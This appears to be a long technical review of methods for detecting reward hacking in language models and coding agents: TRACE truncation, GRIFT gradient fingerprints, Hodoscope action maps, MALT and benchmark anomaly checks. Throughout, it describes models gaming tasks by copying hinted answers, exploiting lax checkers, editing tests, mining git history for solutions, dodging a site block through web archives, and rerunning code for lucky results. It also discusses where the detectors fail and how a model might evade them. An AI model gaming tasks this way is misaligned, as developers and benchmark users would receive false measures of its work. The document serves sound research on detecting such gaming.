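A policy's distance from a trusted policy also doesn't show whether it is gaming or has found a better honest solution. Vaniver raised this objection to mechanistic anomaly detection, and it is especially relevant here because the trusted policy is deliberately mediocre. Polynomaly is now mainly of historical interest. One of its trusted networks has a single hidden layer of four units, and the detector classifies whole policies, whereas a developer training a language model usually wants to know which responses are gamed.

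### An isolation forest

An isolation forest is a standard outlier test that makes no assumption about the direction in which bad samples lie. It repeatedly splits the data at random values until each sample is alone. Unusual samples need fewer splits, so they get higher outlier scores.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) compared an isolation forest with a combination of six detectors, each built for a particular category of gaming. The test set had 2,156 labelled episodes from video games and simulated control tasks, of which 21.3% involved gaming. The isolation forest had an F1 score of 67.2% and the combination 80.0%. Flagging every episode would have scored 35%, so the isolation forest could distinguish gaming from other episodes to some extent. The combinations of task and training algorithm in the test were new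 to the detectors, but the categories of gaming were all ones their designers had anticipated.

These figures come from the July 2025 version. In January 2026, Shihab and colleagues posted a revision under the current title, and its abstract describes a different method. The new detector changes features that shouldn't affect the score, such as formatting, and checks whether the score depends on them. Yet the abstract reports the same precision (78.4%) and recall (81.7%) as the earlier version, on the same number of labelled episodes. Two different detectors would be unlikely to produce identical figures. Until it is clear which method produced them, they are weak evidence for either one.

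### Cutting the reasoning short

Reading the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers may not reveal gaming, because a model that has found the answer in its prompt can still write a plausible derivation. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector for such hidden gaming, called TRACE (unrelated to a dataset of the same name). It is based on the assumption that gaming is easier than solving the task, so a model that games should be able to get its reward before it has done much reasoning.

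They trained models with four loopholes:

- In some maths problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number.
- In others, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- Some programming prompts contained the solution, along with an instruction not to cheat.
- In other programming tasks, any program containing the word "else" got full marks.

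To score a response, the detector cuts the model's reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer immediately each time. For maths, it samples five answers at each point and records the share that earn the reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. Two invented responses show the difference:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
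|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Answer copied from the ID | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

Both responses earn the full reward in the end, and the reasoning in both may look equally careful. The detector flags a response if its score is above the model's average score before reinforcement learning. It therefore needs no labels, but it needs a trusted reference model and the ability to run the reward function many times.

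Wang, Joshi and colleagues changed the loophole to determine which responses were gamed. If a model succeeded with the correct hint but failed with a wrong one, they counted its response as gamed. When the loophole was a faulty checker, they ran the response through a correct one.

TRACE detected gaming better than a language model judge that reads the reasoning and decides whether it is honest. In tests of a single gaming model on maths prompts with and without hints, TRACE had an F1 score close to 1.0 and the judge about 0.7. On programming, the scores were about 0.6 and below 0.1. TRACE's score also rose above 0.8 in a more realistic experiment in which only a quarter of the maths problems contained a hint.

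The trick with negative numbers shows why reading a model's reasoning can fail to reveal gaming. The model worked through a problem normally and added a minus sign at the end, so nearly all of its reasoning looked fine. But when the detector cut the reasoning short, the model's answers were already negative.

In the tests on a single model, the honest group included successes on prompts without a loophole, so the score could partly measure whether a shortcut was available rather than whether the model used it. A model that has learned to copy hints may copy one when forced to answer early, even on a problem it would otherwise have solved. But availability isn't the whole explanation, because TRACE also distinguished the gaming models' responses from those of models trained without loopholes when both received the same prompts with hints.

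### Finding a loophole nobody has named

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also used TRACE to look for an unknown loophole. They took the maths model that had received hints in a quarter of its problems, divided its responses into two clusters by TRACE score, and asked a language model what distinguished the clusters. It identified the problem IDs. When they divided the responses by the reader's verdicts instead, the language model didn't find the loophole.

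This is more useful to a developer than a list of suspicious responses because it lets them close the loophole. It is also one of the few results in which nobody told the system what kind of gaming to look for. But it is a single case with a simple loophole that affected a large share of the data, and the researchers expect real loopholes to be subtler.

The underlying assumption also limits which loopholes TRACE can find. A model can often guess the answer to a multiple-choice question without reasoning, so an early correct answer is weak evidence of gaming. It is also weak evidence when the problem is easy and the model solves it at once, then explains it at length. A smaller model that exploited the "else" loophole stopped writing any reasoning, so TRACE had no reasoning to cut short.

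Some gaming takes effort. In one experiment, the researchers disguised the answer as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. Models took longer to learn to use these hints but eventually earned nearly the full reward. A large model reading the reasoning could catch the more complicated cases, because the model being trained had to write out the calculation. Reading and truncation may therefore be complementary. An agent that spends an hour finding a way into the test files would probably not register as low-effort under TRACE, but it would leave a long record of what it did.

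### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, use gradients to find gaming. Their method, GRIFT, works as follows:

1. Collect responses from the model at some point in its training.
2. Choose the five layers whose activations differ most from those of the layer before.
3. Attach adapters to these layers. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that can be trained while the rest of the model stays fixed.
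4. For each response, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapters, treating the response as if it were a training sample.
5. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to reduce it to 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to a length of 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
6. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means.
7. Have someone inspect the 16 responses closest to the centre of each cluster and decide which cluster is the gaming one.
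8. Score every response by its distances from the two centres.

If $d_{\text{gamed}}$ and $d_{\text{honest}}$ are the squared distances to the centres, the score is

$$S = \frac{e^{-d_{\text{gamed}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{gamed}}} + e^{-d_{\text{honest}}}}.$$

A response with squared distances of 0.5 and 0.9 gets a score of 0.60. Scores above one half mean the response is closer to the gaming cluster.

GraCeFul also clusters gradients, but it takes them from the output layer, whereas GRIFT takes them from layers inside the model. Using only five layers makes GRIFT faster and more accurate. On logic questions, its F1 score at the first checkpoint was 83% with five layers and 73% with adapters on every layer. GRIFT is still slow, with a reported average of 2.8 minutes per response, so 10,000 responses would take about 20 days without parallel computing.

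A simplified example shows why the direction of a gradient might reveal gaming. Suppose the probability p that a model games rises with a single parameter along a logistic (S-shaped) curve. The gradient of the loss with respect to that parameter is then −(1−p) for a gamed response and p for an honest one. The sizes of these gradients change as the model learns to game, but their signs don't, so scaling them to length 1 always gives −1 for a gamed response and +1 for an honest one. In a real model, most of the gradient reflects the rest of the text, so gamed and honest responses would separate much less cleanly.

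### How well GRIFT found gaming

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested GRIFT on three tasks. Two came from the TRACE experiments: the maths problems with the answer in the ID and the programming tasks with the solution in the prompt. For these two, they counted a response as honest if it was still correct when the hint was wrong.

The third task was AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions with no planted hint. A model can get these right by guessing, so GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning in each response was sound. Its instructions were to fail any response with a material error in its reasoning. A model that made an honest mistake but still chose the right answer would therefore count as gaming. Because this definition is so broad, GRIFT may be better described on this task as a detector of bad reasoning.

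| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Language model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Programming | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Maths, before gaming dominated | 67–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |

The figures are F1 scores. TRACE's maths scores are low here but nearly perfect in its own paper, and the two papers tested different stages of training. In the TRACE paper, Wang, Joshi and colleagues started measuring on maths once the gaming model was earning more reward than an honest one. GRIFT's maths tests began earlier, when gaming was less common. TRACE may need gaming to be well established before it can detect it. Misuse of TRACE is an unlikely explanation, because one of the GRIFT researchers was also the first author of the TRACE paper.

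The readers were Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion parameters, or 32 billion for programming. They date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current off-the-shelf judges can do.

The F1 scores are also hard to interpret by themselves, because they depend on which class is the target. In one comparison of logic responses from an early checkpoint, 226 of 258 were gamed. A detector that labeled every response as gamed would get an F1 score of 93% if the target were gaming and zero if it were honest work. Comparing detectors on the same responses is therefore more informative than the 80% figure.

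Response length may explain GradSentry's results, but GRIFT doesn't appear to be detecting it. At one maths checkpoint, gamed responses averaged 1,538 characters and honest ones 1,461. At the next, the honest ones were longer. Gradient size didn't separate gamed responses from honest ones either.

The experiments don't rule out that GRIFT is detecting difficulty rather than gaming. In the maths and programming tasks, a response counts as honest if the model could solve the problem without a useful hint, and as gamed if it couldn't. The gamed problems are therefore probably harder on average, and hard problems might produce different gradients even in a model that never games. One could test this by comparing gamed responses with honest responses to equally hard problems, using a model trained without the loophole to estimate difficulty.

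### Gradients compared with activations

On the maths task, Wang, Pham and colleagues also clustered activations from the same layers, which makes this close to a test of activation clustering on gaming:

| Training step | GRIFT | Activations, clustered | Text embeddings, clustered | Activations, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
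| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. Activations did better than embeddings and worse than gradients until step 20.

The last column is puzzling because the clustering did better than the classifier at the first three checkpoints, even though only the classifier had labelled examples. K-means with two centres separates the samples with a flat boundary, which a linear classifier could in principle have learned. The classifier's failure therefore probably has more to do with how the researchers trained it than with what the activations contain.

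By step 20, the model gamed 92% of the problems, and all three clustering methods failed. Unlike an outlier test, GRIFT doesn't assume that gamed responses are in the minority, because a reviewer decides which cluster is which. However, k-means tends to make clusters of similar size. If 920 of 1,000 responses are gamed and k-means puts 500 in each cluster, a cluster that contains all 80 honest responses is still 84% gamed. Wang, Pham and colleagues argue that detection matters less at such a late stage, and a developer who has been checking since the start of training may agree. But a developer who receives a finished model that already games most of its tasks has no early checkpoints to examine.

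### The inspection, and new loopholes

GRIFT isn't fully unsupervised, as Wang, Pham and colleagues acknowledge, because someone has to inspect 32 responses each time. In the experiments, GPT-5.3 did this in place of a human expert. Nobody told it what the loophole was, but it was instructed to judge whether the response used information "not present in the question", which is a useful clue when the loophole is a hint.

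The inspection reliably picked the right cluster but overestimated how much of it was honest. At the first programming checkpoint, GPT-5.3 judged all the inspected responses from the "honest" cluster to be honest, but the test with wrong hints put the true share of honest responses in the cluster at 59%. GPT-5.3 may have been too lenient, and the inspected responses, which were those nearest the centre, may also have been more honest than the rest. Either way, a developer who treated the whole cluster as safe would have accepted a lot of gaming.

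None of the experiments held out a loophole. GRIFT forms new clusters from each batch of responses and scores that same batch, so it carries nothing over from one loophole to another. One advantage is that it can't overfit to a familiar kind of gaming. It performed well on three tasks with the same basic settings, though the researchers also used the logic and maths tasks to compare different settings.

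A harder test would include a second, rarer loophole. Suppose 40% of a model's responses copy the problem ID and 3% exploit a bug in the checker. K-means would probably divide the responses by whether they copy the ID, and the 3% that exploit the bug could fall in either cluster. A reviewer who reads only the responses nearest the cluster centres might never see the bug being exploited. Something similar may have happened in the logic experiment, where a third group of fingerprints appeared late in training. The researchers blame this group for a fall in the F1 score from 83% to 77%.

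Using more clusters did not help k-means on maths at step 10, where it scored 0.75 with two clusters, 0.72 with three and 0.63 with four. HDBSCAN, which CUBE uses to avoid choosing the number of clusters in advance, scored 0.57. This suggests that the gamed and honest fingerprints lie in different areas but don't form clearly separate groups.

### Filtering out gamed responses

Wang, Pham and colleagues then used GRIFT to train better models. They stopped reinforcement learning before gaming became dominant, collected new responses, and kept those with correct final answers. They used a detector to remove the ones that looked gamed, then trained the model on the rest.

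| Training | Maths, true accuracy | Programming, true accuracy | Logic, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loophole in training | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Loophole, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Then trained on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Then trained on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Then trained on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

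True accuracy counts only answers that pass the test with wrong hints. On maths, the model's true accuracy was 37.1% with GRIFT and 5.7% with no intervention. Most of that difference comes from stopping early, which alone gave 30.5%. Training on GRIFT's selection added another 6.6 points, but a random selection would have added 1.5. To stop at the right time, a developer would also have to notice gaming spreading, which the reward doesn't show.

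GRIFT's advantage over TRACE on maths is about nine questions out of 440, which could easily be chance. The programming results are more convincing, because GRIFT was the only filter that improved the model, while training on the other two selections made it worse than it had been when it stopped. GRIFT also reduced the model's success rate on programming prompts with a hint from 49.5% to 32.8%. On maths, that success rate rose slightly, from 42.0% to 45.7%, so filtering didn't remove the habit there.

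The quality of the selected data helps explain the maths result. About 88% of the responses GRIFT selected passed the test with wrong hints, compared with 71% of TRACE's. The 12% that failed is about ten times the share of gamed responses that led to widespread gaming in two of Khalifa and colleagues' models. Wang, Pham and colleagues trained on the filtered responses but did not report a further round of reinforcement learning with the loophole still open.

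Filtering once also gives the model little chance to adapt to the detector. Wang, Joshi and colleagues did not test penalising high TRACE scores throughout training, but they expect that this would teach the model to game in ways that keep the score low, for instance by using the loophole only at the end of its reasoning.

### What a low loss could mean

Anti-Backdoor Learning finds poisoned examples by their low loss early in training. The same method might find gaming if, as TRACE assumes, gaming is easier than honest work. But in reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses itself, which changes what the loss measures. The loss on a response is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would write it, so a low loss means the text is typical of the model.

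Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its attempts and always writes exactly the same text when it does. Its honest attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 different texts. The loss on a cheating response is ln(100), or 4.6, and the loss on an honest one is about 6.9. Cheating has the lower loss because it is repetitive, even though it is rare. If the cheating rate rises to 96%, the losses become 0.04 and 10.1. A filter for low loss would work in both cases, and better in the second.

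Using low loss to detect gaming works only if the cheating is more repetitive than honest work. Overwriting a test file with the same line each time meets this condition, but copying a problem ID and then inventing a new derivation for every problem does not. A model that refuses difficult requests with a stock phrase would also have a low loss, even though it isn't gaming anything.

Comparing the loss before and after reinforcement learning might be more useful. In the same example, training that raises the cheating rate from 1% to 96% lowers the loss on cheating by about 4.6 and raises the loss on honest responses by 3.2. The comparison would show what training had strengthened, but it would also flag any honest technique the model had just learned, so someone would still have to look at the results.

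The evidence so far is not encouraging. Wang, Joshi and colleagues tracked the KL loss, which measures how far a model has moved from its starting point and is essentially the average of this change over the model's responses. It rose similarly in models that gamed and models that didn't. An average could hide differences between responses, but they did not report the change for each one.

A closer equivalent of Anti-Backdoor Learning would be to save the rewarded responses, train a copy of the original model on them, and measure which ones it learns fastest. The copy would not have learned the gaming yet, so a fast drop in loss would again indicate that a response is easy to learn. None of these experiments tried this.

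### Which poison detectors have been tried

None of these experiments used influence functions to trace gaming back to the training samples that caused it, but GRIFT already computes most of what this would require. Multiplying two fingerprints gives approximately one term of TracIn's sum, with gradient lengths removed, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalised version. Given one gamed response, a developer could therefore rank earlier rewarded responses by how strongly each pushed the model in the same direction. The developer would need to save the model's attempts as well as the checkpoints, because in reinforcement learning the attempts are the training data.

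The table lists the main families of poison detectors and what the training experiments discussed here found when they applied them to gaming.

| Family | Used on poison by | Tried on gaming in these experiments? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of greatest variance | Spectral signatures, SPECTRE | No | – |
| Clustering activations | Chen and colleagues, CUBE | Yes, as a comparison for GRIFT | F1 of 0.61–0.66 on maths, then 0.20 once 92% of responses were gamed |
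| Clustering gradients | GraCeFul | Yes, GRIFT | F1 of about 0.8 on logic and programming; 0.67–0.77 on maths, then 0.16 |
| Spread of a single gradient | GradSentry | No | – |
| Low loss early in training | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Only a related measure, the KL loss | Rose alike with and without gaming |
| Influence functions | TracIn, renormalised influence | No | – |
| Distance from trusted activations | EleutherAI's Mahalanobis and quantum entropy scores | No | – |
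| Random changes to the parameters | Keenan and colleagues | No | – |
| Comparison with a trusted model's behaviour | Sun and colleagues | Yes, Polynomaly | AUROC of 45–89%, depending on the task and measure |

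## Records of real agents: comparing groups to find gaming

Detectors based on activations or gradients need the model's weights. People who run benchmarks often have only records of the commands each agent ran, the files it edited and the output it got back. A single benchmark can produce tens of thousands of actions, nearly all of them routine. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a tool that suggests which ones a person should read.

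### Why compare groups

Hodoscope looks for actions that one group takes more often than other groups do. The groups can be different models working on the same tasks, or one model working on different sets of tasks. Flagging rare actions instead would miss common gaming and pick up many harmless oddities, such as mistyped commands.

Comparing groups assumes that gaming is more common in some groups than in others, rather than that bad samples are a minority. Gaming could make up most of a model's actions and still stand out if other models do less of it. Harmless variety also matters less. If every group's work is half in Python and half in JavaScript, the difference between the languages cancels out.

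The spread of gaming rates on CheatBench supports this assumption. The company Superconductor also found 12 runs in which an agent searched for the reference solution, 10 by Grok 4.5 and 2 by Composer 2.5. It found none by other models, which also fits the assumption, although these are counts rather than rates.

### From commands to a map

Hodoscope works as follows:

1. Split each agent's run into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
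2. Have a language model describe each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely reason. The description leaves out the names of files and libraries, so that searches for a function in two different projects get nearly the same text.
3. Turn each description into 3,072 numbers with an embedding model.
4. Reduce these to two numbers with t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together on a flat map.
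5. Estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, by placing a small smooth hill on every action and adding up the hills.
6. Subtract the average density of the other groups.

If there are K groups and $\hat{f}_g(p)$ is the density of group g at point p, the difference is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat{f}_{g'}(p).$$

Each group's density adds up to 1 over the whole map, so a group with more actions doesn't automatically get higher values. Suppose three models have densities of 0.17, 0.01 and 0.03 at some point. The difference for the first model is its density minus the average of the other two, 0.17 − 0.02 = 0.15, and the map shows that area in red when the reviewer selects this model. If all three had a density of 0.17, the difference would be zero.

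The formula subtracts densities rather than dividing them, so it can miss a rare habit. An action that goes from 0% to 1% of a group's actions produces a smaller difference than a harmless one that goes from 25% to 30%, if both cover the same area of the map. Gaming that makes up 1% of the actions stands out only if its descriptions are so alike that they form a narrow, tall peak.

A reviewer can click on any point to read the original action. Hodoscope also produces a ranked list, which starts with the action where the difference is largest. To choose each later action, it multiplies a weight based on the difference by the distance to the nearest action already on the list, and picks the action with the highest score. Including the distance stops one cluster from filling the list. For example, an action with a weight of 0.3 at a distance of 2 scores 0.6, so it comes before one with a weight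 of 0.8 at a distance of 0.5, which scores 0.4.

Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, nearly all of it for the descriptions. The descriptions rely partly on a language model's judgement, because it has to guess the agent's reason. They also discard detail. If an honest bug fix and a line that returns the expected answer are both described as "edited a source file", they land in the same place on the map.

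### An unknown loophole in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark in which an agent has to rewrite a real software project after most of its code has been removed. The benchmark left the project's git history in place, so an agent could list the project's past versions with the command "git log", look up the original code and copy it.

Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on Commit0 and saw a cluster of git-history actions that was distinctive of MiniMax-M2.5. By a strict rule, 163 of its 940 actions exploited the history. They reported the problem to OpenHands, which runs a public ranking of coding models, and Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, describes the repair. Agents now get a copy of the project without its past versions. OpenHands published new results for five models:

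| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to solving three once it had to write the code. It also took almost four times as long. The lower score and longer time are strong evidence that it had been copying.

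The other four models each solved two fewer tasks after the repair. Neubig thinks they had used the history to some degree, but a score on 16 tasks could change by that much between two runs. DeepSeek also got faster, although a model that had lost a shortcut would be expected to slow down. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, the tool's announcement, reports that Claude Opus also copied from the history, as MiniMax-M2.5 did.

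### Two loopholes that were already known

For ImpossibleBench, the researchers compared GPT-5's actions on the original software tasks with those on versions that an agent can pass only by cheating. By reading 12 actions, they found edits to tests, code that treats the tested inputs as special cases, and hidden variables that make a program behave differently when a test calls it again.

This result is less impressive as a discovery than the one on Commit0. Two of the three researchers had built ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it looked like. The comparison also relied on tasks designed to provoke gaming, which a developer searching for an unknown loophole wouldn't have. Contradictory tests probably change honest behaviour too, for instance by making an agent rerun the tests more often.

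SWE-bench measures how well agents fix known bugs in real projects. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 had tested their model in outdated environments whose git history still included the later fixes. Zhong and colleagues compared about 4,000 of the model's actions with about 8,000 by four other models and found a visible cluster of "git log" commands, although only 79 of the model's actions (2.0%) used that command. Including "git show", which displays the contents of a past version, brings the count to 132.

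According to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developers corrected the model's score from 81.4% to 76.2%. A habit that makes up a few percent of the actions can therefore affect the result a good deal. But the map can't show why the models differed. If the other four ran in repaired environments, they had no future fixes to find, and the cluster would reflect the set-up as much as the model.

This loophole is easy to close once someone has found it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes doing so before a test begins by removing all history dated after the bug report.

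### How much reading the comparison saves

To measure how much reading this saves, the researchers wrote strict rules for clear cases of gaming: edits to test files on ImpossibleBench, and commands that exploit git history on the other two. They then counted how many actions in the suspect group a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, each on a random half of the actions.

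| Way of choosing actions | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any use of density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without descriptions (raw text) | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, cheaper language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Distance from other groups' clusters (HDBSCAN) | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| At random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached a clear case within about four actions each time, while random selection required reading 6 to 23 times as many. The advantage was smallest on Commit0 because MiniMax-M2.5 used the history so often that about one in six actions was an example.

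The second row weakens the case for comparing groups, the paper's main idea. Without that comparison, the tool starts where the suspect model's own actions are densest, and this worked almost as well on Commit0 and SWE-bench. Commands that search git history are so similar that they form a dense cluster by themselves. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the figure of 62 had a standard deviation of 72 across repetitions.

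The evidence against ordinary outlier tests is clearer. When the tool ignored density, it picked whatever lay farthest from the actions already chosen, so it favoured isolated oddities. On average, this was worse than picking at random in all three cases. HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that CUBE uses on poisoned text, formed clusters from the other groups' actions and ranked the suspect group's actions by how poorly they fitted. It did better on two of the cases but much worse on SWE-bench, even though the researchers used the known answers to choose its settings. They attribute its weakness to being unable to distinguish a one-off oddity from a pattern that one model keeps repeating.

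Descriptions mattered most on SWE-bench, probably because raw commands are full of project-specific names, which make actions cluster by project. The quality of the language models mattered little. GPT-4o-mini and an embedding model, both from 2024, did about as well as the newer ones.

Clear cases are less frequent in the list after the first one. The top 20 actions contained on average 5.6 clear cases on Commit0, 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. The rules miss subtler gaming, so the real numbers may be higher, but a reviewer can still expect to read many legitimate actions.

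### Recognising what the map turns up

These figures measure when a gamed action appears on the list, not when a reviewer realises that it is gaming. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the "git log" actions from an IQuest run and asked whether anything was suspicious. It called the action "a routine investigation step", but flagged it at once when they described the known exploit and asked again.

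This example covers one action and one judge, so it is weak evidence of how often judges fail. A person who saw only the command might also see nothing wrong with it, because programmers often consult git history. The map shows that one model consults it far more than the others do, which is a reason to look at what that model found there.

Once a reviewer has recognised a kind of gaming, a judge can look for more of it. Zhong and colleagues picked six examples from the ImpossibleBench map and added them to a judge's instructions. The AUROC of GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and that of GPT-4.1 from 0.68 to 0.71. But the AUROC of a stronger judge, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and at a false-positive rate of 5% it caught 58% of the gamed runs, down from 86%. The researchers suspect that the examples drew its attention away from other kinds of cheating.

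### What a comparison of groups can miss

Hodoscope highlights patterns, and a person decides which ones are gaming. Because the method doesn't classify actions itself, the researchers report no recall, the share of all gaming that it finds. Its three successes show that it can find a loophole, but not how many it would miss.

Comparing groups can't reveal a loophole that every group uses equally. One can instead compare the model with itself before reinforcement learning, or with its behavior on a benchmark without the loophole. But the map would then also highlight new legitimate techniques, a problem Pan and colleagues' detector shares.

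The researchers also warn that gaming that occurs in only a very few runs may not form a visible cluster. Those runs might contain the most inventive exploits, which a developer would particularly want to see.

Gaming can also consist of ordinary actions in an unusual combination. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the model ran the same code repeatedly to get a lucky measurement. The model's notes included "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". Each run was a normal action for a programming agent. Since Hodoscope describes actions one at a time, its map would show at most that the model ran its code more often than others did.

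### Scores that look too good

An implausible score can also be a sign of gaming, and looking for one takes less work than making a map. In October 2025, METR released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent records from 21 models, for testing judges. To find natural cases of gaming for the dataset, METR's staff investigated anomalous scores, searched the records for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and had language models classify some of the records. A person reviewed every case of gaming before it went into the dataset.

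In one case, an agent had to make a training script run faster. It linked to the original model and presented it as the newly trained one, so no training took place. A script that skips training could finish almost instantly, and a result like that makes an evaluator look closer.

The search produced 103 natural examples. METR warns against using MALT to estimate how common gaming is, because its selection of records favoured some tasks and behaviours. For the same reason, MALT probably contains little gaming that gets a believable score and leaves no telltale words, so a detector that does well on it may still miss such cases. Another 8,229 records are labelled harmless although nobody reviewed them, and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be about 490 records, several times the number of known natural examples, though the errors may not all be gaming.

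Anomalous scores have also exposed gaming during training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a model at the AI company Poolside that improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend, to about 64%, because it had been finding the solutions in git history. The score stood out because it would have put the model at the top of the public ranking, ahead of much larger models, and because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way.

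The gaming continued after the loophole was closed. The agent tried to download the project from GitHub, and when Poolside blocked that site, it searched web archives and package collections. Staff found these later methods by reviewing individual runs, partly with the help of AI agents. Some cases were hard to judge even on review. In one, the agent found a program on its author's website that solved a similar problem, and used it as inspiration without copying it.

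A sudden jump on one benchmark is easy to notice, but gaming that spreads slowly would look like ordinary progress. Cursor, which makes a code editor, tests for gaming directly by rerunning two benchmarks with the git history removed and most network access blocked, then comparing each model's score with its usual one. This method doesn't require reading any records, but it can reveal only gaming that depends on the git history or the network.

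### Searches of training and deployment records

AI developers have far more records than benchmark maintainers do, and some have published how they search them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) groups millions of conversations by topic so that staff can spot patterns nobody had thought to look for. According to the notes page *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic later used tools that summarise summaries to review several hundred thousand training records of Claude Mythos Preview for gaming. The notes page on Clio says that model's system card also includes Clio clusters, but as part of a study of the model's welfare.

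OpenAI has used users' reactions as an anomaly signal. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. The language models then grouped their diagnoses into themes. Without a list of faults to look for, they recovered known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. This approach is unlikely to work in training, where there is usually no user to react when an agent edits a test.

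In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues come closer to detecting gaming. They take real conversations with an older model, have a new model write the next reply, and run an automated audit of the replies for unfamiliar faults. They report that this would have revealed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before its release. OpenAI describes this as a habit of calling the search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. The test was retrospective, so OpenAI already knew about the habit.

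Estimating how often a known habit will occur is a separate problem. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Even at the real rate, a map of 4,000 replies, like the IQuest one, would contain only one or two cases, too few to form a cluster.

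## Judges and trained classifiers on unfamiliar gaming

An unsupervised detector is worth using only if it finds gaming that a language-model judge misses. Classifiers trained on labelled gaming are a second baseline.

### Why a pooled score can flatter a judge

RH-Detect combines eleven public datasets, but Quan and colleagues tested their six judges on only six of the datasets. Those six contain 5,021 test units, each a task with one model's response, and about half of the responses are gamed. The best AUROC, 0.962, is for all the units pooled together.

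AUROC compares pairs of one gamed and one honest response. After pooling, the two responses come from different datasets in about 71% of pairs, and in those pairs a detector may separate them for reasons unrelated to gaming. Suppose one dataset has 90 gamed and 10 honest responses, and another has 10 gamed and 90 honest. A detector that gives every response in the first dataset a score of 0.9 and every response in the second a score of 0.1 can't tell gamed from honest responses within either dataset, but its pooled AUROC is 0.90.

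RH-Detect's datasets are nearly balanced, so this effect should be small there. Their unequal sizes probably matter more. Two of them, School of Reward Hacks and a collection by the researcher Jozdien, supply 73% of the units, and both consist of single responses, not agent runs. When each dataset counts equally, the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash falls from 0.962 to 0.943 and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 0.960 to 0.951, which puts Gemini first. GPT-5 Nano's AUROC, however, rises from 0.817 to 0.857.

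### The gap on agent records

Two of the six datasets, METR's MALT and the TRACE dataset (not the TRACE method), contain long records of agents using tools. The four strongest judges that Quan and colleagues ran on all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two.

| Judge | Accuracy, other four datasets | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | AUROC, other four | AUROC, MALT and TRACE |
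|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | 0.978 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | 0.978 | 0.902 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | 0.958 | 0.847 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | 0.913 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | 0.805 | 0.871 |

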